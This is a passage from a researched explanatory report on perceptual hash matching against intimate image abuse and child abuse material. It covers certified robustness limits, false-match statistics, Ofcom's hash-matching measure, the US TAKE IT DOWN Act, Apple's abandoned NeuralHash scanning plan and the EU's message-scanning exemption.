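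The measured increase in false matches was small. HybridHash went from one false match in 2,000 unrelated pairs to six, and four other hashes stayed at zero. But 2,000 pairs are far too few to show whether the increase would be small in practice. At a rate of six in 2,000, checking one upload against a list of 2 million would produce about 6,000 false matches, and even a result of zero is compatible with a rate of one in 1,000.

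Hardening can also visibly alter a photo. For HybridHash and DINOHash, the hardened photos scored 0.73 and 0.70 for structural similarity to the originals, and Sun and colleagues describe visible differences in texture. The two CertPHash versions needed much smaller changes, with scores of 0.92 and 0.99. A weaker setting would make the changes less visible but also reduce the protection.

### What a certified radius of 0.3 covers

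The vote also yields a proof. If a large majority of the noisy comparisons match, a small change to the upload cannot reverse the result, because the noisy copies of the changed picture are mostly ones that the original could also have produced. The guarantee is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, which Sun and colleagues set at 0.10, and p is a cautious estimate of the share of comparisons that match. Φ⁻¹(p) converts that share into standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. R, the certified radius, is the total change an attacker can make without overturning the vote. It is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value.

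Suppose all 5,000 comparisons match. The true share of matches could still be slightly below 100%, and the statistical test, which allows a one-in-1,000 risk of error, gives a lower bound of 99.86%. That corresponds to 2.993 standard deviations, so R is 0.2993. If an attacker changes the upload by 0.1, the share of matches could fall as low as 97.7%. A change of 0.2 could lower it to 84%, and a change of 0.2993 could lower it to 50%, where a majority is no longer certain.

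Seven of the eight hashes have an average certified radius of exactly 0.2993, the maximum possible with 5,000 comparisons. That maximum would rise slowly with more comparisons, to about 0.43 with a million unanimous ones.

Sun and colleagues calculate this for pictures of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A total change of 0.2993, spread evenly, is 0.00034 per value, less than a tenth of one brightness step. Image files can only store whole steps, so an attacker who stays within the radius can change at most 5,824 values (0.7%) by one step each. Nobody could see such a change. The smallest attack in the experiments, with a total change of 40, is more than 130 times the radius. The low evasion rates at that strength are therefore supported only by experiments, and a better attack could overturn them.

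The proof does not help with a crop for the same reason. Its distance measure is based on the differences between values at the same position in the two pictures. After cropping and resizing, nearly every pixel shows a slightly different part of the scene. Even if the typical value changed by only five steps, the total distance would be about 17, nearly 60 times the radius. A person sees the same photo, but by this measure it is very different. SSCD's certified radius of 0.2993 is therefore consistent with its missing 79% of light crops.

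CertPHash's proof has the same gap. Its limit of eight steps on every pixel value allows far more total change than DualShield's radius, but shifting a picture by a few pixels usually changes some values by much more than eight steps. Both teams could only test crops and rotations by experiment.

### Photos that are already online

Hardening, like watermarking, must be applied to a photo before publication, so it comes too late for the woman's staff portrait. Her employer could post a hardened replacement, but that would not change the copies in search engines, archives and other people's folders. Only the vote can still be used for such a photo, and on its own it left white-box evasion at 43.8% and hardly affected black-box evasion.

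Hardening suits fakes even less, because a fake is first published by the abuser or the tool that made it, and neither is likely to harden it to protect the person depicted. An AI company could harden every picture its model produces, but it would also have to keep a list of them all, and the makers of tools without safeguards would not take part. Hardening works best when the owner controls the first release, as with a new portrait or a photographer's catalogue, and the owner could add an invisible watermark at the same time.

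To use the vote, the service has to add noise to the listed picture as well as to the upload, so it needs either the picture or a stock of hashes made from noisy copies of it. StopNCII has neither. A victim's browser could make these hashes before she deletes the file, but the list would become many times longer, and each extra hash might reveal a little more about an intimate picture. The service would also have to hash every upload many times. Sun and colleagues used 100 noisy comparisons for each decision and then 5,000 for the certificate, and they describe the amount of computing required as an unsolved problem.

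## What British and American rules ask of a platform when a hash matches

StopNCII started as a voluntary scheme, but ignoring it has become risky in Britain. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that carry their users' posts to take proportionate steps against illegal content, and Ofcom's codes of practice list steps that satisfy the Act. A measure on hash matching for intimate image abuse came into force as part of those codes on 30 September 2026.

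A company can still choose a different method. DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice*, which the government's technology department wrote for Parliament, explains that a company following the code counts as having met its duty. A company using another method must keep a record and explain how its approach meets the duty. Departing from the code does not in itself make a company liable, though courts must take the code into account. In September, Ofcom (2026) said that firms without hash matching must prove that other means work equally well, and that firms that breach their duties face fines of up to 10% of global annual revenue.

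### Which services and which pictures

The measure in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), laid before Parliament in June, covers services where people can post pictures or videos and the risk of intimate image abuse is high. The services must also be mainly pornographic, have more than 700,000 monthly UK users, or store and share files. Large services are covered at medium risk too. A parallel measure applies to large general search engines, whatever their level of risk. Companies assess their own risk, so one that wants to avoid the measure has some room to rate its risk lower.

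The check applies only to content that users communicate publicly and that people in the UK may come across, so it does not cover private messages. Ofcom still focused its enforcement on messaging and adult sites, presumably including messaging because many of those apps also have open channels and groups.

The measure covers pictures that users generate on a service as well as those they upload. It would cover a fake that Grok posts in a public thread on X, but a fake made seconds earlier won't match any hash on a list. The measure doesn't cover the staff portrait itself, because Ofcom ties the measure to the criminal offences of sharing or threatening to share intimate images. It probably doesn't cover an editing service that returns a picture only to the person who requested it either, since the Act defines these services by whether one user's content can reach another. Parliament has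 separately made it an offence to make or supply AI tools that can create intimate images.

A service should use perceptual hashing for photos, but may use cryptographic hashing for videos if its hash list offers nothing better. This exception fits StopNCII's MD5 video hashes. The service should check new pictures before UK users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards, and check everything already on the service within a reasonable time. Checking existing content matters to someone who adds a picture to a hash list years after it first appeared.

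The list must contain hashes of a significant number of pictures, and the service must keep it updated and secure. In *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), Ofcom says it aims for a list at least as good as StopNCII's. *Ofcom updates Codes to recommend proactive technology*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, says a company should use an outside list unless its own is at least as good. StopNCII's is the only shared list for adult intimate images, so it is the only real option for most companies.

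Connecting to StopNCII does not take much engineering time. The chief executive of OnlyFans told a parliamentary committee in 2024 that it took about 80 hours to set up and then four or five hours a month.

### From a match to a removal

Ofcom calls a hash on a list verified if somebody had determined that the image was intimate image abuse when the hash was added. Every other hash is unverified. When the woman from the staff page lists the fake she saved, nobody at StopNCII sees the image, so her entry starts out unverified.

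If a man then posts the fake on a forum within the measure's scope, and it is the first upload there to match her hash, the forum has to treat the match as a reason to suspect illegal content and review the picture. The forum may remove later matches with her hash, and any match with a verified hash, without a review if it is confident enough in its matching. Otherwise it has to review them too. If the forum changes its matching threshold, the next match counts as a first match again.

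This protects people who post innocent pictures less than it seems to. The first upload to match may be a lookalike, such as another woman's holiday photo with a similar layout. The reviewer clears the photo and learns nothing about the listed fake, but the next match is no longer the first. Whether the forum then removes pictures automatically depends on how reliable it judges its matching to be.

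The review need not involve a person. Under Ofcom's draft guidance, for example, a company may need human reviewers for a first match with an unverified hash if it has no automated tool for deciding whether a picture is intimate. A classifier could make that decision, but neither a classifier nor a person can tell from a picture whether its subject agreed to its publication, so the hash's listing has to serve as the main evidence on consent.

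People should still review an "appropriate proportion" of matches, and Ofcom sets no percentage. Under the draft guidance, people should review more matches when the list is unverified or the threshold favours recall, unless other technology checks the results. They can review fewer when the company has good grounds for trusting its matching and a delay would leave a victim's picture online. Companies should also consider how a mistake would harm the person who posted, including through lost subscriptions or advertising income, and how quickly they can undo it.

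The guidance also asks reviewers to look at pictures that the matching missed, found through user reports or sampling, to see what it fails to catch. Hash tests done outside the companies cannot supply this information. A service using PDQ would presumably find many cropped copies among the missed pictures.

Ofcom does not prescribe a matching threshold. When balancing precision and recall, a company should consider how common intimate image abuse is on its service, what share of its matches are false, and how well it finds its mistakes. It has to record how it struck the balance and review that balance at least every six months. The measure does not require it to publish the record.

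### Taking a hash off the list

If a company decides that a hash is not of intimate image abuse, it should take reasonable steps to have the hash removed from any list it uses. It may decide this after seeing the original picture, because an innocent upload matched the hash, or on other reasonable grounds. With perceptual hashing, it can rely on an innocent upload only if it believes the upload's hash is exactly the same as the listed one.

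The restriction makes sense. If a colleague's innocent portrait matches the woman's entry at a distance of 12, the entry may still be genuine, and deleting it would let the fake circulate. An identical hash is much better evidence that the two pictures are the same. Exact collisions engineered for PhotoDNA weaken that evidence, because an abuser could use one to get a genuine entry deleted.

When a company finds intimate image abuse that is on none of the hash lists it uses, it should also take reasonable steps to get the hash added to each of them. This is the only part of the measure that can help a victim who has no copy of the picture. It is especially useful for AI fakes because the platform already has the file.

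### Enforcement in the first weeks

Ofcom opened an enforcement programme on 9 September, three weeks before the measure took effect. *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (Ofcom, 2026), updated on 26 October, reports that Ofcom had been in contact with 25 services it considers high-risk, several of which were connecting to StopNCII. Ofcom had also opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it does not name because of what the sites contain. It withheld names for the same reason in March, when it announced an investigation into the provider of two image boards (Ofcom, 2026), months before the hash-matching measure existed.

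Several other services responded by blocking visitors from the UK. This largely addresses Ofcom's concern with what people in the UK can encounter, but does little for the woman in the picture. The picture stays online, and anyone abroad can see it, download it and post it elsewhere. Ofcom says it is monitoring the blocks.

It is too early to tell whether the measure reduces abuse. In May the regulator admitted to ITV News that companies' compliance was "not where we would want it to be", according to STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*. A rise in confirmed matches would be a useful sign of progress. StopNCII's partners had confirmed 37,772 by the end of August 2025, when the list held about 1.85 million hashes. A year earlier, Microsoft had reported acting on far more images in Bing alone, so the two counts must measure different things, perhaps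 blocked uploads for StopNCII and search results for Microsoft.

### Forty-eight hours in the United States

The American rule starts with a complaint. Since 19 May 2026, a platform that receives a valid request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act has had 48 hours to remove an intimate picture published without consent, together with "known identical copies". The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this part of the Act, which covers AI fakes as well as real photos. (The Act is separate from Take It Down, the older hash list for people under 18.)

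A removal request needs a signature, enough information to find the picture, a brief statement of good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual, and contact details, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The person making the request does not need an account on the platform.

| | British measure | US Act |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A match with a listed hash, with no complaint to the platform | A request to the platform that carries the picture |
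| Where it applies | Public content on services in scope | Social media, image sharing, gaming and messaging, among others |
| Copies | Whatever the chosen threshold treats as a match | "Known identical copies" |
| Time | On upload or as soon as practicable | 48 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10% of global annual revenue | $53,088 per violation |

Britain now has a 48-hour removal rule as well, and Ofcom plans to consult before the end of 2026 on how its codes should reflect it.

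The FTC only suggests that companies consider hashing pictures they have already removed, so that the same ones do not come back, and sharing the hashes with StopNCII for adults or the Take It Down list for minors. In British terms these would be verified hashes, because a platform had seen the picture before listing its hash. The FTC does not discuss matching thresholds, false matches or human review in its guidance.

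It also leaves open whether a cropped copy counts as identical. In ordinary English it does not, since part of the picture is missing. But requiring identical bytes would defeat the rule's purpose, because any re-saved copy would escape it. The FTC also calls the copies "duplicate" photos or videos, which most people would take to include a re-saved copy but probably not a crop.

Orrick notes that nobody yet knows what "reasonable efforts" to find identical copies means, and suggests that companies consider perceptual hashing because it can detect altered copies. For now, it is safest for a victim to assume she will have to report a cropped version separately, which starts a new 48-hour period. Even a platform that follows Orrick's suggestion would miss most crops if it used PDQ at Meta's recommended threshold.

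A second fake that Grok generated from the same portrait would not be "identical" on any reading, so she would have to find it and file another complaint.

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Reddit and X, of their obligations (FTC, 2026). On 20 May it sent warning letters to a dozen unnamed companies about apparent violations, but it did not formally find any of them in breach.

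### How often unrelated pictures match

Both countries' rules make companies more likely to rely on hash matching, so the rate of false matches matters more than it did when a few companies used StopNCII voluntarily. Makers' statements about that rate should be kept separate from measurements. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) reports that Meta's researchers described a PDQ distance of 30 or less as good grounds for a confident match, which is advice on where to set the threshold. The one-in-50-billion figure for PhotoDNA is its co-developer's claim, not a published measurement.

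Outside researchers have measured a few error rates on very different collections of pictures. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) chose a PDQ threshold of 0.325 of the hash, or about 83 of the 256 bits, at which 1% of harmless images were flagged.

| Hash and pictures | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ, 50 million pairs of Flickr photos | 31 bits | At least one pair, probably two versions of one scene |
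| PDQ, product photos against a list of about 99,000 | Set by the researchers to allow one false match in 10 million comparisons | 1.0% of unlisted pictures matched something |
| PDQ, harmless images in the surveillance study | About 83 bits | 1% of images flagged |
| PhotoDNA, 20.5 billion pairs of celebrity portraits | 150 | One pair |
| PhotoDNA, the same portraits | 175 | 32 pairs |

The researchers chose the rates in the second and third rows and adjusted the threshold to reach them. In the third row, the threshold that gives a 1% rate happens to equal the average number of bits that a light crop changes, so a service that loosened PDQ enough to catch about half of such crops would have flagged one harmless image in a hundred in that test.

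Only the first row uses PDQ as Meta recommends, and its sample is too small to estimate a rate for a large service. Steinebach, who tested PhotoDNA in normal use, sees avoiding high false positive rates as the main challenge but leaves the choice of threshold to others.

### Why coin tosses are a bad guide to photos

Without data, one could try to estimate the chance of a false match by assuming that each of the 256 bits in two unrelated PDQ hashes has an independent 50% chance of differing. If so, a threshold of 31 would be about 12 standard deviations below the average distance. The chance of a match would be the number of ways to choose 31 or fewer positions out of 256, divided by the 2²⁵⁶ possible patterns of agreement, or roughly 10⁻³⁷.

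A service that compared 100 million uploads a day with a list of 2 million hashes would make 2 × 10¹⁴ comparisons daily. If each comparison had a 10⁻³⁷ chance of a false match, the expected wait for the first one would be billions of times the age of the universe.

McKeown and Buchanan needed only 50 million comparisons to find two Flickr photos just 10 bits apart. Modelling the bits as coin tosses works well for typical pairs of photos, but typical pairs never come near the threshold. The matches come from rare pairs that have something in common, such as two portraits in front of the same studio backdrop. These are light and dark in the same places, so many of their bits agree. The same happens with screenshots of one app, memes built on one template and several shots of one scene.

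With the WhatsApp estimates by Jain and colleagues, we can see how quickly the model fails. The middle column shows what coin tosses would give for the same traffic and list.

| PDQ threshold | False matches a day, coin tosses | False matches a day, Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | About 500 million | About 1.6 billion |
| 85 | About 18 million | About 130 million |
| 70 | About 60 | About 1 million |

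The coin-toss estimate of the match rate is too low by a factor of three at a threshold of 90, and by a factor of more than 10,000 at 70. As the threshold becomes stricter, chance produces hardly any matches, and lookalikes account for nearly all of them. At 31 the estimate is probably useless, although the true rate must be far lower than at 70.

Jain and colleagues assumed that one in 10 million shared images was illegal, or 450 of the 4.5 billion sent each day. At a threshold of 70, the service would therefore have at most 450 real matches among a million false ones.

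### What a small error rate does to a large service

The same difficulty appears at much lower error rates whenever real copies are rare. In an invented example, people upload 100 million pictures to a service in one day, and 100 of them are copies of listed pictures. Matching with 90% recall catches 90 of those copies. The false-match rate here is the chance that an innocent upload matches any picture on the list.

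| False-match rate per upload | False matches | Real copies caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 million | 90 | 0.009% |

A system that wrongly flags only one innocent picture in a million is still wrong about more than half of the pictures it flags, because there are so many innocent uploads. Only the error rate of the matching changes between the rows.

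The precision a service needs depends on what it does with a match. At 47% precision, reviewers would have 190 pictures to check each day, which is manageable for a company of that size, and they would clear the 100 false matches. If software removed every match without review, 100 people would lose innocent posts every day. Real copies would come down as quickly with review as without it only if the reviewers kept up.

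The share of real copies among the files checked affects precision as much as the error rate does. A false-match rate of one in 100,000 gave 8% precision in the example. The IWF's hash-checking service found about one real match in every 780 files, so the same rate there would have produced about 125 false matches alongside 16,000 real ones, or 99% precision. This is why Ofcom asks companies to consider how common the abuse is on their own service. An adult site with many stolen pictures can use a looser threshold than a general social network.

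With StopNCII's 2 million hashes, PDQ would need no more than one false match in 20 trillion comparisons to reach the top row of the example. No published test comes near that many comparisons. Results on celebrity portraits imply that PhotoDNA produces one false match in 10,000 uploads, which would mean a precision of about 1%, though precision on real uploads should be much higher.

A platform could quite easily measure how often its matches are false, because it already compares millions of innocent uploads with the real hash list and its reviewers record which matches were false. Ofcom's six-monthly review will produce these figures inside the companies.

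### Pictures that do not belong on the list

Errors can also arise when the matching works perfectly but the picture should never have been on the list. Ofcom's technical paper names the need to trust the list as one of the main limits of perceptual hashing. StopNCII takes people's word that they appear in the picture and that it is intimate. Checking would require someone to look at the picture, which would put off many of the people the service exists for.

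Critics objected to the lack of verification before Ofcom made its decision. *Ofcom File Scanning* (2025), a briefing from the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, argued that it creates a "high risk of system being abused". DSIT's memorandum reports broad support among the roughly 50 organisations and people who commented on the measure, but also concern that unverified hashes could flag lawful pictures. Ofcom has responded with the review at the first match, extra human review for unverified lists and the duty to remove wrong hashes.

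Those safeguards should defeat an attempt to suppress a politician's press photo, but they work badly for lawful intimate pictures. Suppose a woman sells nude pictures of herself on an adult site, and a former partner who kept copies tries to ruin her income by adding them to the list of pictures whose subjects want them removed. He would have to lie about appearing in them, but nobody checks. A reviewer who sees a nude picture on that list has good reason to take it down. After that first review, the site may remove further copies automatically.

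She would have to appeal, and could presumably show that she is the person in the picture and published it. Ofcom counts users' complaints and appeals among the safeguards for free expression, and its guidance on lost income seems intended for cases like hers. But her earnings would stop before the appeal began.

How often this happens is unknown. The charity that runs StopNCII says it has seen no evidence of malicious listings or widespread false matches, and that no partner has complained of any false matches. Platforms have good reason to notice when press photos are listed, so the lack of complaints is fairly reassuring about that kind of abuse. It is much weaker evidence about intimate pictures listed by the wrong person, because a platform would see those as successful matches.

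Partner companies tag the entries they have confirmed and those that proved false, and all partners can see the tags. The charity is also introducing a way for smaller platforms to prioritise entries that a platform or trusted organisation has checked. This adds some delay between listing and blocking. It would help a moderator avoid blocking the press photo, but it would not establish who consented to what.

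Lawyers and campaigners concerned with free expression object to the principle as well as the list. SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* argues that even a few false positives can interfere disproportionately with lawful speech, however worthy the aim. The article concerned Ofcom's wider 2025 proposals, under which companies would have used many kinds of detection technology on many kinds of content. The objection has less force here because matching known pictures is a much narrower task than judging whether a new post is illegal. It may soon regain some force, since in November 2026 Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) announced further hash matching, for terrorist content, and a consultation next spring on technology to detect a broader range of harms.

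### Victims who have nothing to list

Groups that support victims mostly welcome the measure and want the rules to go further. Refuge, the largest specialist domestic abuse charity in Britain, wants the government to turn Ofcom's separate guidance on the safety of women and girls into an enforceable code. The Domestic Abuse Commissioner's *DAC Response to Ofcom Additional Safety Measures Consultation* (2025) calls the extension of hash matching to adult images an important step forward, and treats the sharing of intimate images as part of a wider pattern of abusers using technology to monitor and control their victims.

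The June text keeps the words "where technically feasible", which had caused unease because they let a company judge for itself whether the measure applies. Supporters of hash matching had asked Ofcom to demand evidence from any company claiming that it could not use it.

The most serious criticism comes from two survivors, Zoe Watts and Amanda Stanhope, who spoke to ITV News when Ofcom announced the measure. Their former partners raped them while they were unconscious, and they say the men took pictures without their knowledge. Both called the measure a step forward, but a woman in their position cannot add a picture she has never seen to a hash list. Watts described women searching the internet for images of themselves because they suspect some exist. An Ofcom official replied that victims would now need to report a picture only once, after which every site covered by the measure could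 check for it.

That answer helps only after somebody has found the first copy. For these women, much depends on whether companies look for abuse that nobody has reported and add its hash to the shared list, as the code asks. A site that earns money from hosting such material has little reason to look for it.

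## Apple's abandoned photo scan and Europe's message scanning: the privacy cost

The British measure covers only public posts. Someone could also send a fake of the woman from the staff page in private messages or keep it in a cloud album, where she would probably never find it. The best evidence on how searching those places affects privacy comes from two attempts to match private pictures at scale, both aimed at images of child sexual abuse.

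### Apple's plan to check photos on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would compare photos with a list of hashes of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud Photos. This is called client-side scanning because the check runs on the user's own device, before the device encrypts or sends the images. Other companies ran such checks on their servers, where they could see every photo. Apple argued that its method was more private because the company would learn nothing about photos that did not match.

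The phone would have used NeuralHash. Apple trained a neural network to turn a photo into a row of numbers that hardly changes when someone edits the photo lightly. NeuralHash then compares that row with 96 fixed dividing planes and writes a 1 or a 0 for each, depending on which side the row falls on. A photo and a lightly edited copy fall on the same side of nearly every plane.

Apple combined this with private set intersection, a method for comparing lists. Hawkes and colleagues later suggested the same method for services like StopNCII. Apple's version worked roughly as follows.

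1. Apple's server scrambles each listed hash with a secret key and puts the results in a large table, which every phone receives. Random values fill the empty places, so nobody can read the list off the phone.

2. The phone hashes a photo and goes to the place in the table where that hash would be if it were on the list.

3. From the photo's hash and whatever it finds there, the phone makes an encryption key. It uses the key to lock a small packet containing a low-resolution copy of the photo, and uploads the packet with the photo.

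4. Apple's server can rebuild the key only if it made the entry in that place from the same hash. The phone never learns whether the photo matched.

Apple put a second layer of encryption inside the first, and could have unlocked the inner layer only after about 30 matches. The design used secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through one point. If the key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, one point reveals nothing about it. A more complicated curve can require 30 points, and each matching packet would have given Apple one. With 29, Apple could not have read any of the low-resolution copies. Phones would also have sent occasional fake matches so that Apple could not count the real ones below the threshold.

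Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's staff would have examined the copies. If the copies showed child abuse, Apple would have closed the account and reported it to NCMEC.

This design lowered recall because private set intersection, as Apple used it, tests whether two hashes are identical. Apple could not loosen a Hamming distance threshold to catch near matches. The 2023 tests by McKeown and Buchanan suggest that Apple would have missed some re-saved copies and probably most cropped ones.

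### Why thirty accidents are so unlikely

Apple said it had tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not child abuse material, and that three matched the list. To be cautious, it assumed a false match rate of one in a million, more than thirty times worse. It promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be less than one in a trillion per year.

Someone who uploads 10,000 photos a year should expect 0.01 false matches a year at that assumed rate, or one per century. If false matches happen independently, the chance of getting exactly k of them is

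e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

where m is the expected number. Adding up the chances for every k from the threshold upwards gives the chance that an innocent account reaches it in a year.

| Matches needed | 10,000 photos a year | 1 million photos a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 26% |
| 5 | 1 in 1.2 trillion | 1 in 270 |
| 10 | Less than 1 in 10²⁶ | 1 in 9 million |
| 30 | Less than 1 in 10⁹² | Less than 1 in 10³² |

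A threshold of five matches would have been enough to keep Apple's promise to the ordinary user. Apple chose 30 because it allowed for a photo library larger than any customer had. On the same assumptions, 30 matches would keep the promise even for someone who uploaded five million photos a year.

The formula holds only if false matches are independent from photo to photo, and they are not. Twenty shots of one scene have similar hashes, so if one matches by accident, others may too.

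The error rate also depends on what the photos show. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found NeuralHash collisions among about 65,000 face photos, which form only about two billion pairs. Apple's test found three matches in at least a trillion comparisons, assuming its list had 10,000 entries or more. Portraits resemble one another more than they resemble abuse images, so Apple's rate may have been right for its purpose but would be far too optimistic for a list of portraits.

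The formula and its one-in-a-trillion figure cover only accidental matches, not those someone makes on purpose. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software, and other people produced collisions within hours. If an attacker sends someone 30 doctored pictures and a messaging app saves them to the photo library, the recipient's account gets 30 certain matches.

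Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one. It also planned to run a second, secret hash on its server before any person looked at the copies. To frame someone, an attacker would have needed the hashes of listed images and would have had to fool both the second hash and the reviewer. This would have been difficult, though perhaps less so with legal pornography, which a reviewer might misjudge from a small, blurred copy. Evading detection would have been easy, since changing one bit of the image's hash was enough.

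### Why Apple dropped it

The most damaging objection was that a government could demand that Apple add other images to the list, since nothing in the protocol depends on what the listed pictures show. More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan. Apple answered that it would refuse such demands and would include only hashes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. But a promise to refuse is weaker protection than being unable to comply, and Apple paused the plan in September 2021.

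In December 2022 Apple told *Wired* that it had abandoned its photo-scanning plan. The same week, it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos, which prevents Apple from reading them. In August 2023 an Apple executive explained the decision in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, and largely adopted the critics' arguments. He wrote that scanning for one kind of content would open the way to bulk surveillance and to demands to search other encrypted systems.

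Apple kept Communication Safety, another feature it announced in 2021. On a child's device, a classifier looks for nudity in pictures and blurs those it flags. It uses no hash list and reports nothing to Apple. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*, wondered whether this would satisfy European rules on scanning messages. A reader replied that the feature protects children from nudity, whereas the European proposal aims to catch adults who share abuse material.

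In December 2024 victims of child sexual abuse sued Apple for abandoning its planned photo scan. In February 2025 the company stopped offering encrypted iCloud storage to new British users, after the British government reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data.

### Europe's exemption for scanning messages

The European Union's rules on the confidentiality of communications have covered webmail and messaging services since December 2020, which put companies that searched messages for child abuse images in breach. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption that let companies continue scanning voluntarily, and later extended it to 3 April 2026. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists the companies that scan as Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app.

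On 26 March 2026 Parliament rejected a further extension of the ePrivacy exemption by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The head of Europol expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, as Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports. The exemption lapsed, and a day later Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*.

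The EU restored the exemption in July as Regulation 2026/1881, which runs until 3 April 2028. This followed what Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, describes as a political manoeuvre by Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola. The regulation still excludes encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

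The European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to rule out client-side scanning too, since a phone that checks a picture just before encrypting it is checking a message it will encrypt. Companies must use the least intrusive technology available, keep errors as low as possible and give users a way to complain. A person must confirm any newly detected image or suspected grooming (an adult's sexual approach to a child) before the company reports it, but the text does not require this for matches with known images.

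The permanent rules have been under negotiation since May 2022. The European Commission's first draft included client-side scanning of encrypted messages. Parliament rejected that, and so did the member states after years of argument, according to Rudl. The remaining dispute is over how far companies may search unencrypted messages. Parliament wants searches to target individual users, with a judge's approval, and to look only for known material. At least nine member states want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable cited in the news digest *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

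Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reports that a sixth round of talks, on 29 September, brought no agreement on private chats. By late November the negotiators had at least provisionally left encrypted messages out. On 1 December the French news outlet Contexte published a leaked proposal from Ireland, which currently chairs the member states' side. According to Reuter, the proposal would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the voluntary rules. The German Bar Association warns that this could let companies choose to introduce client-side scanning.

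The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), written before the meeting by a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the rules, described it as a vote on a negotiating mandate. As of 5 December there is no deal, and the next talks with Parliament are due on 8 December. If those talks fail, the temporary exemption still covers companies until April 2028.

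### What the official error figures count

The exemption requires companies to report their mistakes. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) collects their figures, which measure different things.

| Company | What it counted as an error in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm | 10 of 1,834 (0.54%) |
| Meta | Items on which it had acted but reversed itself after an appeal | About 1,800 of 1.5 million (0.12%) |
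| Yubo | Suspected new images or grooming on which moderators took no action | 13% |
| Microsoft | Nothing, because it lacked the data | None |

Google's figure covers only hash matching and Yubo's covers only classifiers, so these two give the clearest comparison. Hash matching only checks whether a picture resembles one that somebody has already examined, while a classifier has to classify an unfamiliar picture or conversation by its meaning, so it unsurprisingly errs far more often. The two services have different users, though, so not all of the gap comes from the technology. Google's rate was 1.14% a year earlier, when reviewers rejected 18 of 1,576 matches.

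Meta's low figure is less trustworthy because it counts only the mistakes that users contested successfully, and people accused of sharing child abuse images may well prefer not to argue.

Each of these figures is the share of flagged items that were wrong. Calculating the chance that an innocent picture matches requires the number of innocent pictures checked, which Google did not supply. Microsoft did give a total for 2024, when it processed 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified about 26,000 as child abuse material. If its matching had erred once in a million pictures, as Apple assumed for NeuralHash, it would have produced 9,600 false matches in addition to those. At the rate Apple measured, it would have produced about 290.

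A correct match can also concern no crime in the country that receives the report. Germany's federal criminal police (BKA) received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, according to the interior ministry, the BKA and the government's commissioner on child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). Of these, 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law and 99,375, or 48%, were not. A Bundestag paper gives 89,336 relevant reports for 2023, just under half of that year's total.

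The 48% is not an error rate for hashes. The reports include suspected grooming and new images as well as known ones, and they come from social networks as well as messaging services. Companies apply their own rules and mostly American law, while the German police apply German law, so the police would receive reports they cannot use even if the hash function were perfect. Either way, the person reported loses privacy, because the police have received a report about them.

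Even relevant reports seldom turn into separate cases. The German police passed cases to the state authorities about 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. Several reports can concern one suspect, so the remaining 90,000 can't be counted as failures. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases.

The European Commission concludes that it cannot determine from the data whether the scanning is proportionate, but it sees no sign that the scanning is disproportionate. It bases its optimism about accuracy partly on an unexplained figure of one false match in 50 billion.

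### What matching private pictures costs, and whom

1. The company processes everybody's pictures, and nearly all the people who bear this cost have done nothing wrong. Microsoft's figures work out at one find for every 370,000 items checked. LinkedIn processed more than 22 million images and 2 million videos from the EU in 2024 and found one illegal image. The European Parliament and Council accept in the text of the exemption that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users. Apple's protocol would have reduced what the company learned, but the phone would still have examined every photo on its way to iCloud.

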